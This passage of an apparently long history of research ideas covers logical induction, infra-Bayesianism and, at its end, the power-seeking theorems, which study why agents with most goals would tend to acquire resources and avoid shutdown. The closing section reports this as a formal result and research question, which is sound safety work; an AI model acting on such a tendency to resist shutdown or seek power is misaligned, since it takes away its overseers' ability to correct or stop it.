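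He joined MIRI full time in December and devised a harder version of the test, which his algorithm failed. This was probably the test in the forum post *Benford Test with Gaps*, which mixes in undecidable sentences, so feedback on some predictions never arrives. In January 2016 he found a solution, using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose, and they began a joint paper.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, explain why late feedback makes it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose forecasters must predict a series of fair coins, the first once before seeing the result, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. The best prediction is always 0.5, which loses a quarter of a point each time under the paper's scoring rule. A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty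 loses nothing when the coin shows heads and a full point when it shows tails. About nine tenths of all predictions so far concern the latest coin, so whenever that coin shows heads, the gambler's average loss over all predictions is at most about a tenth of a point, which beats the forecaster who predicts 0.5. Whenever the coin shows tails, the gambler falls far behind, so the ranking keeps reversing forever.

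The paper's algorithm compares two forecasters only on predictions that each came after feedback on the one before, so a gambler can no longer get credit repeatedly for one lucky guess. If some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions, the algorithm's predictions converge to them. The algorithm offers no guarantee if even the best forecaster in the pool falls short of that. Within weeks of this work, which treated gamblers as a problem to guard against, Garrabrant had made them the basis of a new criterion, though his account does not connect the two.

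### The walk to work in February 2016

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant saw that the Benford test and coherence in the limit were special cases of one condition. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market, where a gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees each day's prices, and bets whenever it likes. The condition is that no such gambler can make unlimited gains. One type of gambler can make unlimited gains if the market fails the Benford test, and another type can if the market is not coherent in the limit.

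He told Demski and everyone at MIRI's office. Taylor was the first to point out that they could use continuity, as in the work on reflective oracles. If a gambler's bets vary continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem can supply prices at which the gambler has nothing to gain. The same day, the two of them showed that there is a market no continuous gambler can exploit, and that such a market passes the Benford test and is coherent in the limit.

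Around 1930, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because someone whose beliefs break those laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for logical uncertainty. A bookie who has computed a digit of π can take money with certainty from anyone who hasn't, so only someone who knows every logical truth is safe. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard.

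*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) names Dutch-book arguments as a key inspiration for its criterion. A reader of Garrabrant's account found the market the least expected part and asked how far these arguments had suggested it. The reply was somewhere between "very" and "crucially" important, though it was worded as a prediction rather than a memory. The paper also credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's case for bringing computational complexity into the subject, and notes a strong resemblance to a 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets. The ingredients of the February idea were therefore already in print, and Garrabrant added the recognition that a limited kind of Dutch book covered both of his goals.

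### A trader that buys both sides

In the finished theory, a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which the reasoner must both buy and sell shares in it. Suppose the reasoner one day prices a sentence φ at 45 cents and its negation at 35 cents.

| Purchase | Cost | Worth if φ is true | Worth if φ is false |
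|---|---|---|---|
| One share of φ | $0.45 | $1 | $0 |
| One share of "not φ" | $0.35 | $0 | $1 |
| Both | $0.80 | $1 | $1 |

A trader who buys both gains 20 cents whether φ is true or false. If the prices never change and the trader repeats the purchase every day, it gains $20 in a hundred days without ever risking a loss. This works even if φ is undecidable.

This trader isn't quite legal, because "buy one share of each whenever the prices total less than $1" jumps from one share to none as the total reaches $1. A legal version buys an amount of each share equal to the gap between the total and $1. With a total of $0.80, it buys 0.2 of a share of each and gains 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 cents. If the gap on day n is gₙ, its total gain is g₁² + g₂² + g₃² and so on. To keep this sum finite, the reasoner has to shrink the gap to zero. A mirror-image trader sells both shares when the prices total more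 than $1, so the total has to approach $1. Garrabrant's 2013 proposal had corrected such sums directly, whereas here the reasoner corrects them to avoid losing money to traders.

A different trader enforces the Benford test. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the first digit is 1" at 40 cents, the trader sells shares at that price and pays out about 30 cents a share on average. Its profit grows without limit, as long as it stakes little enough each time to survive a losing streak.

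To state the criterion exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues define the following terms:

- **Deductive process:** A program that publishes a growing list of theorems, for example all those with proofs of at most n characters by day n.
- **Trader:** A program that, in time polynomial in n, produces a strategy for day n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell of each sentence, as a continuous function of the prices so far.
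- **Plausible world:** An assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true.
- **Exploitation:** A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Because shares are valued in plausible worlds, a trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list of theorems, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

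### How a fixed point sets each day's prices

The prices depend on what the traders would do, and the traders' actions depend on the prices. For example, a sentence χ could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the market's version of "my probability is less than one half". A trader should buy χ below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. If it switches abruptly, it makes a trade at every price. A trader whose trades change continuously with the price must pass through zero on the way from buying to selling, so it makes no trade at some price.

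The algorithm in the paper handles all traders together.

1. List all the traders and combine them into one "trading firm", which takes in more of them each day. The firm limits how much each can lose and gives later traders smaller shares of its capital, so its total possible loss is finite. If any single trader could gain without limit, the firm would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
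2. For any list of today's prices, work out what the firm would trade. Raise the price of whatever it would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This maps lists of prices to lists of prices, and the map is continuous because the firm's strategy is.
3. By Brouwer's theorem some list of prices maps to itself. At those prices the firm trades nothing, except that it may buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can bring a profit.
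4. Search through lists of fractions for prices close enough to the fixed point that the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Continuity guarantees that the search succeeds.

The firm can then gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1 over all time. Since the firm cannot gain without limit, no trader can. Unlike the existence proof for probabilistic truth, this proof yields an algorithm, because approximate prices are enough.

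### What followed without further design

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from reasoning about logic. Its algorithm has the first 12. According to the paper, the algorithm was designed for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders. The other ten follow from the logical induction criterion.

For example, suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, so the only way to prove the claim for a given input n is to run the program on n. A logical inductor will still eventually give the nth claim a probability near 1 by day n, however long the computation would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones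 that were still far from being proved.

Logical inductors also learn frequencies. If no efficient algorithm can predict the late digits of π, for example, they assign a probability of about 10% to a given one being a 7. They avoid complete certainty about sentences that the axioms leave undecided. They estimate their own current probabilities with growing accuracy, and they treat their future beliefs as more reliable than their present ones. The Löbian obstacle prevents this kind of self-trust in an agent that acts only on proofs.

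Gaifman's condition, a traditional requirement of growing certainty about universal statements, had to be dropped because it is incompatible with the combination of computability and coherence in the limit. It resembles the condition studied at the July 2013 workshop.

The paper does not present its ideas in the order they were discovered. In 2015 Garrabrant was trying to combine learned frequencies with coherence in the limit, both among the ten properties the paper derives, rather than to weaken the Dutch book standard. He found the more general condition last, and by his account the first market that met both goals already had essentially all the properties in the final paper.

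### The steps and how long they took

| When | Who | Step | Kind | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Garrabrant | Probabilities from repeatedly corrected sums | Construction, without proof | At most six months |
| 2014 | Garrabrant and Demski | Dropping that proposal | Giving up an approach | At most eight months after they met |
| Autumn 2014 | Garrabrant | The Benford test | Criterion | Soon after the August visit |
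| To March 2015 | Garrabrant and the Los Angeles group | An algorithm that passes it | Construction, proof | About six months |
| Around May 2015 | Garrabrant | One framework for both algorithms | Reframing | Unrecorded |
| Around May 2015 | Garrabrant | The goal of passing the test and being coherent in the limit | Problem choice | Open for about ten months |
| July 2015 | Garrabrant | Inductive coherence | Criterion | Within a three-week course |
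| Autumn 2015 | Fallenstein | A method that achieves it | Construction, proof | About two months |
| November 2015 | Garrabrant | A cleaner algorithm with sleeping experts | Construction | Eight months after the ugly one |
| December 2015 – January 2016 | Garrabrant, with Taylor's lemma | A harder test and a solution | Criterion, construction | One to two months |
| February 2016 | Garrabrant | Both goals as one condition on gamblers | Reframing, criterion | A walk to work |
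| The same day | Taylor | Restricting gamblers to continuous strategies | Definition | Hours |
| The same day | Garrabrant and Taylor | A market that meets the condition | Construction, proof | Hours |
| February – September 2016 | The paper's five authors | A clean theory and full proofs | Definition, proof | About six months |

The documents support the order of these steps and most of the dates. Garrabrant recalls that the February idea achieved his goal of roughly the last ten months, which fits a start in about May 2015, though a reader had to correct the date he first gave for the discovery. There is no record of the walk from the time. The two papers on inductive coherence and delayed feedback don't help document it, although both came out in April 2016, when their authors already had the stronger result. MIRI was then still undecided about making logical induction public, and the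 delayed-feedback paper leaves the problem of matching a merely good forecaster to future work.

The February proof took Garrabrant and Taylor a day, but they had already spent months on its parts. Garrabrant had two precise tests for any new idea, and Taylor had worked with Christiano and Fallenstein on reflective oracles, where continuity and fixed points serve the same purpose as in the proof.

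### What the result does not give

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it searches for prices by brute force while simulating an ever-growing list of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The guarantees of logical induction also concern only the long run. The criterion allows a trader any finite gain, so a reasoner could price every sentence at $1 for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. A theorem that the price of the nth sentence approaches the right value by day n gives no useful indication of when the prices become good. Someone who consults a logical inductor about a particular conjecture on a particular day therefore has no assurance that its answer is sensible.

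The algorithm also does not make decisions. It cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a choice, or judge whether further thought is worthwhile. The philosopher David Corfield raised a related objection in the comments on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a post that introduced the paper to other mathematicians. He thought the most interesting question was what gives a mathematician reasoned confidence in a conjecture, and that much of the answer lay in noticing analogies between different areas.

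Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn one kind of analogy. If a fast program can list two sequences of hard statements whose truth values usually agree, the inductor's prices come to reflect the connection. Mike Shulman, another participant, found this interesting but doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as matching lists of statements. Yuan answered that how people use analogies is mainly a question for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

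## Infra-Bayesianism, from incomplete models to a new theory

Logical induction does not assume realizability, but a logical inductor only makes forecasts. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and act well in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate who had worked for years as a software engineer, came up with almost all of its ideas. Alexander Appel filled in the proofs and wrote up the results.

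A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. If one hypothesis describes the environment exactly, the merging of opinions theorem guarantees that the learner's predictions converge to the right ones. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Kosoy said that a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is easy to compute, because it can only use hypotheses that it has the resources to compute. This belief is false when the agent is smaller than its world.

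A mistake about one part of the world can also spoil a learner's beliefs about another. Suppose a learner watches a string of bits in which 60% of the even-numbered bits are 1. Its first hypothesis gets this right but predicts that 90% of the odd-numbered bits are 1. Its second hypothesis treats every bit as a fair coin toss. If half of the odd bits turn out to be 1, they lower the first hypothesis's probability far more than the even bits raise it. The learner becomes nearly certain of the second hypothesis and ends up wrong about the even bits. Kosoy described this kind of failure to Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

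Some theorems cover Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are all false, but they assume the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a fixed statistical pattern. Kosoy objects that the physical world will do this only at its heat death.

### Hypotheses that cover part of the world

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For example, the model "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give this statement probability 1. The set allows every possible distribution over the odd bits, and the model doesn't assign probabilities to these alternatives. An incomplete model combines ordinary probability with uncertainty that has no probabilities attached, which economists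 call Knightian uncertainty.

For a single bit, a distribution is the probability that the bit is 1, so a closed convex set of distributions is an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Kosoy's forecasts are prices in a betting market, as in logical induction. Suppose a gambler buys shares in "the bit is 1" when the price is below 0.3 and sells them when it is above 0.45. If the model is true, these bets make money on average, whatever the exact probability inside the interval. So if the gambler makes no lasting profit, the prices must approach the interval. More generally, when a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the set. Without convexity, such a bet may not exist. For example, if the set contained only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, no bet at a price of 0.5 would have a positive expected gain under both.

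The main theorem applies to any countable list of incomplete models that meets certain technical conditions. With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every model on the list that is true of the environment. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses the same definition for rules that predict only some positions in a sequence.

### A short summary that grew into a theory

A forecaster only makes observations, whereas a reinforcement learning agent also takes actions and collects rewards. Kosoy wrote several posts on how to extend incomplete models to reinforcement learning. One of them, on rewards that the agent cannot perceive, provided a suitable space of environments.

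*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted in August 2020 by Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa Kosoy, gives the first account of what happened next. Appel had found Kosoy's scattered posts interesting and planned to write them up in one short post. When the two went into the details, the existing ideas did not really work. Then, Appel writes, "Vanessa ran across the true mathematical thing", which included the earlier ideas as special cases. The planned short post turned into a series that took five months and replaced everything Kosoy had written about incomplete models. Appel credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, but says the series would not exist without both of them.

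Appel doesn't say which detail failed. It was probably updating, because Appel and Kosoy report that they could find no good update rule for a set of environments. There is also no account of how Kosoy found the more general object, which was the most important step in this history.

Some of the theory was already in print. Decision theorists and economists had long used convex sets of distributions, under the name imprecise probability. Kosoy told Filan that when she began, she had probably heard the general idea but had read little about it. A year later she acknowledged to Filan that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule, stated in terms of orderings of policies. She considers three things new: the rule's mathematical form, its combination with reinforcement learning theory, and its use in problems where something predicts the agent.

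### The first requirement: updates that respect earlier plans

An agent with a set of possible environments but no probabilities over them needs a rule for choosing a policy. Kosoy and Appel use maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. They use the name Murphy, after Murphy's law, for the imagined adversary that picks the worst environment for the agent's policy.

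They then set three requirements. The first is dynamic consistency. If one plan for what to do after a certain observation looks better than another in advance, it must still look better after the observation.

Diffractor and Vanessa use two environments to show how hard this is. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land, then says "heads" or "tails".

- **COPY** pays 1 if the agent says what the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
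- **REVERSE HEADS** pays 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to choose what to say on heads. If it plans to say "heads", it expects 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "tails", it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, so saying "tails" is the better plan.

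Now the coin shows heads. The naive update keeps the environments that are still possible and ignores what would have happened on tails. Heads had the same probability in both environments, so both remain. Saying "heads" yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" yields the reverse. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

The solution is for the agent to keep track of the utility it would have earned on tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent adds this to half of what it can earn now, because heads had probability one half.

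| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", naive update | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", naive update | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", with the other branch | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", with the other branch | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The last two rows match the values calculated before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan.

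This calculation requires two numbers that an ordinary updated distribution does not contain. One is the probability that each environment gave to the observation. If one environment gave it 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, a naive update discards that difference and treats the two equally. Kosoy and Appel therefore don't rescale the updated distributions to total 1. They work with measures, which are like probability distributions except that their totals can differ from 1.

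Scaling alone would make matters worse. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the second distribution can now contribute at most 0.01, so it will usually be the worst case precisely because it predicted badly. The other number, the utility from the branches that didn't happen, corrects this. A hypothesis in the new theory is thus a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a constant. The value of a utility function f is the lowest value of

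m(f) + b

over all pairs in the set, where m(f) is the sum of the utilities weighted by m. A set of such pairs that meets some further conditions, such as being closed and convex, is an infradistribution. Some of the proofs also use measures with negative parts, as long as b is large enough to keep the total from going below zero.

Kosoy prefers an equivalent description that leaves out the sets. One can define an ordinary probability distribution by the expected value it gives each function, where the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For an infradistribution, the value of a mixture can be higher than the average value of its parts. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst case of 0, and so does a bet that pays 1 on tails, but taking half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain. An agent that uses the theory therefore has a reason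 to hedge, as in mathematical models of risk aversion.

To be dynamically consistent, an infra-Bayesian agent has to know its goals before it can update, because the constant b depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in the other branches. A Bayesian can first work out what to believe and then what to do about it.

One reader of the series doubted that the agent should always follow its earlier plan, and changed the example so that saying "heads" on heads pays 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS. Planning to say "tails" still has the better worst case in advance, 0.5 against 0.3. But once the coin shows heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, so the reader thought the agent should now say "heads". Kosoy replied that one could question Bayes' rule in the same way, since it also ties present beliefs to past ones. Her main argument was that guarantees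 about learning are defined from the starting point, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with it. She accepted that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning.

### The second requirement: no differences without consequences

Two hypotheses should count as different only if they can lead to different behaviour or results. Sets of environments fail this requirement. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or 1, and a set contains two environments, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. Adding a third environment, where the outcome matches the action, creates a different set. But the third environment gives the same outcome as the first if the agent takes action 0, and the same outcome as the second if it takes action 1, so nothing the agent could do would reveal the difference between the two sets.

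Kosoy and Appel therefore took the belief function as their basic object instead. It assigns to each policy the set of results the policy might lead to, expressed as measures with constants. In the example, adding the third environment doesn't change the belief function.

### The third requirement: environments that predict the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor offers an agent two boxes, and the agent can take either the first box alone or both. The second box holds $1,000. The first holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Agents that take only the first box leave with $1 million, and agents that take both leave with $1,000. But causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

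Hypotheses in reinforcement learning specify how the world responds to the agent's actions, so they cannot directly describe this predictor, which responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy's solution, the Nirvana trick, replaces the policy-dependent environment with a set of policy-independent ones, each with a fixed prediction built in. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it enters Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

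| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both, with Nirvana | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction is now never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor were always right and takes one box. The hypothesis fits everything the agent will observe, since a perfect predictor never makes the mistake that would lead to Nirvana. The trick requires deterministic policies, because an agent that tossed a coin would sometimes contradict any fixed prediction, and every environment would then look infinitely good.

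The same method applies to counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950. An agent that sees heads and ignores the tails branch will refuse to pay, while an infra-Bayesian agent will pay. This agrees with updateless decision theory, which holds that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Decision theorists had described that view informally, and Kosoy says infra-Bayesianism was the first theory to define it mathematically.

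Kosoy told Filan that she first introduced infinite reward ad hoc. She and Appel then noticed that it follows from allowing empty sets. If a hypothesis assigns no possible results to an event, the event cannot happen under that hypothesis. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity, because the set has no member below any number, however large. Under maximin, infinite reward for a wrong prediction therefore means that the predictor is never wrong. In a later comment on the 2020 post, Appel wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out" of the most elegant version of the mathematics.

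The trick fails in one variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent can see into the first box, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. Murphy can suppose that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and so leaves the first one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. In general, the theory cannot handle environments that depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy and Appel found that they could get around this either by giving such situations infinitesimal probabilities or by adding a little random noise, so that the box is sometimes full regardless. Kosoy called both methods a little hacky, and suggested that the limitation might be acceptable as a condition on which decision problems are fair.

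### How Kosoy describes her method

When Filan asked Kosoy how she does research, she said that she translates informal problems into mathematics and solves the mathematics, and that each activity informs the other. If a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for its purpose, she revises its assumptions. Sometimes the mathematics suggests a new way to think about the informal problem.

Kosoy starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave a result to prove that doesn't follow directly from the definitions. Once she has that result to build on, she removes the assumptions one at a time. Different lines of research begin with different simplifications and have to merge as these are removed.

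The history partly fits this description. The 2017 paper dropped realizability but still assumed that the learner only watches, and the later posts removed that assumption. The Nirvana trick also worked before it was explained. But Kosoy was describing her general habits, more than a year after the discovery, and nothing she said shows how she got from the failed sets of environments to measures with constants. Appel exposed that failure by trying to explain the existing ideas.

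The three requirements may not all have come before the solution either. The published version of the third mentions the Nirvana trick by name, so at least its wording came after Kosoy thought of the trick.

| Date | Who | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Kosoy | Hypotheses that cover only part of the world | Definition |
| 2017 | Kosoy, building on logical induction | A market that learns every true incomplete model | Construction, proof |
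| By 2020 | Kosoy | A space of environments for agents that act | Definition |
| 2020 | Appel | Writing up the scattered posts | Problem choice |
| 2020 | Appel and Kosoy | Dropping plain sets of environments | Giving up an approach |
| 2020 | Appel and Kosoy | The three requirements | Criterion |
| 2020 | Kosoy | Measures with an added constant | Definition |
| 2020 | Kosoy | A predictor as a set of fixed predictions, with Nirvana | Reframing |
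| 2020 | Appel, from sketches | Full proofs | Proof |
| By 2021 | Kosoy and Appel | Empty sets for impossible events | Reframing |

### Why plan for the worst?

Readers objected most often to maximin. One wrote that in the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody should choose a policy on that basis. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian has a prior over many hypotheses and uses maximin only within each one. Some hypotheses put a limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that they are true, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

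A hypothesis has no effect on an agent's choices if nothing the agent does matters under it. Suppose that an agent gives 95% probability to an ordinary gambling game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a deadly meteor. Every action has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, so it adds the same amount to the value of each action and doesn't change which one is best. It affects the choice only if some actions keep their value even when the meteor comes. A reader suggested tearful goodbyes as an example, and Appel agreed that the agent might call its parents if doing so barely lowered its payoff in the ordinary world.

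The choice of maximin is harder to explain. One reader noted that an agent that assumed both the best case and infinite punishment for wrong predictions would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy agreed, but said that only assuming the worst case gives a guarantee. If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn those hypotheses, then in the long run it gets at least the utility it could guarantee under that hypothesis. This is a good reason to use maximin for someone who wants provable safety, but it doesn't show that rationality requires maximin.

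The guarantee depends on which hypotheses an agent can learn, a question Appel called a big unstudied problem in 2020. If Murphy picks a biased coin once and then tosses it repeatedly, the agent can learn the bias and predict well. But if Murphy can pick a new bias before every toss, the agent can learn nothing from past tosses, and no strategy helps.

### The 2023 review and later results

A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism appeared on LessWrong in February 2023. By then Kosoy and Appel had applied the theory to a new problem in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. An agent's hypotheses normally describe what the agent will observe, so even simple laws of physics need a long, complicated addition to translate them into observations such as camera pixels. In the paper, hypotheses instead describe the universe from outside, and the agent searches that universe for places where its own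 program is running.

The reviewer distinguished internal results, which matter only to people already working on the theory, from external results, which answer questions that others might ask. In the discussion that followed, the reviewer counted one result, on how a learner can come to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as external. Most of the other results offered in the theory's defence seemed internal. The reviewer agreed that physicalism addressed an external question, but doubted that it succeeded. The strongest objection to physicalism, in Kosoy's own view, is that it requires that running more computations never makes the world worse, and human preferences don't seem to work that way. Every solution she knows of has philosophical consequences that she finds strange.

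The theory's difficulty also made it hard for outsiders to judge. Kosoy estimated that only three people fully understood the 2020 series, according to the discussion of the review. The series now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete, and recommends an introduction by Brittany Gelb instead.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, partly answered the question of which hypotheses an agent can learn. A learner's regret is how far its reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Foster and colleagues had measured the difficulty of a class of problems with a "decision-estimation coefficient", which compares what the learner loses in a round with the information it gains. Appel and Kosoy extended this to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ,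 but they are close enough to determine exactly when a learner can achieve power-law learning, in which average regret shrinks at least as fast as some negative power of the number of rounds.

The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for the subject. It improved the best known bounds on how much reward a learner loses in two problems. Kosoy had introduced one of them, but Tian and colleagues had studied the other in 2021, so the improvement on that one is an external result by the reviewer's standard. Appel and Kosoy don't address how much computation the learner needs, so one that achieves the bounds may be too slow to run.

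*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary reinforcement learners. Maximin optimises worst-case performance, so the theory predicts that infra-Bayesian agents will have an advantage there. They could still get less reward on average.

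## The power-seeking theorems

The power-seeking theorems concern what agents with very different goals would tend to do in the same situation. They grew out of an informal claim by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some things help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other researchers, including Yann LeCun, replied that machines need not share the human drive for power.

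In 2015 Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of the claim for an agent that moves resources between separate regions of a universe. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and could gain more utility elsewhere by using that region's resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls this plausible but unsurprising. The result assumes indifference to a region, so it doesn't show how many goals would lead an agent to seek power.

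### From side effects to power

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, came to the question of power-seeking from a more practical one, how to keep an agent from causing unwanted side effects. For example, a robot told to cross a room may break a vase on the way because its goal doesn't mention vases. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats such side effects as changes in the agent's attainable utility, which is how well it could achieve a given goal from its present situation. The method rewards the agent for its task and penalises it for changing its attainable utility for a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one test environment, the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it, and the penalty favours the longer path.

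The other goals were reward functions that the experimenters generated at random, so they contained no information about what people wanted. Turner didn't know why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should prevent damage that people care about. He told Filan on AXRP in 2021 that he wrote the power paper to find out. He worked out what the method would do in very small environments and realised that the explanation would also be relevant to instrumental convergence. The method penalises an agent for losing an option that matters for many random goals, and agents with most of those goals would avoid losing it anyway.

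The penalty method still had problems. For example, an agent might open a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, closing the door counts as a change, so the penalty discourages it. Turner had no clean remedy in 2021. By then he had also lost much of his hope that limits on impact could make very powerful AI safe, partly because competing developers would each be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact.

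### A definition of power

Turner worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward any policy can collect starting from state s.

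He took power to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into a formula by averaging over a probability distribution of reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s)).

They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step, because the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1 − γ). Without it, the values would usually grow indefinitely as γ approaches 1.

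Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a hallway with two doors. Each door leads to a room where the agent stays forever. Every state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

- **Shutdown:** The agent receives the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
- **Hallway:** The agent picks the room with the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

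Turner calls one action power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Entering the hallway is therefore power-seeking relative to shutting down. Showing that entering the hallway is also usually the best choice requires a separate argument.

If γ is close to 1, the single reward in the hallway hardly matters. Shutting down is then optimal only if the shutdown state has the highest reward of the three lasting states. By symmetry, each of the three has the highest reward with probability 1/3, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 2/3.

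The two values of 2/3 agree by coincidence. The POWER value depends on the uniform distribution, while the probability is the same whenever the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. With 100 rooms, the probability of avoiding shutdown would be 100/101. If γ is close to 0, however, only the next state's reward matters, and each action is optimal with probability one half.

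### From probabilities to permutations

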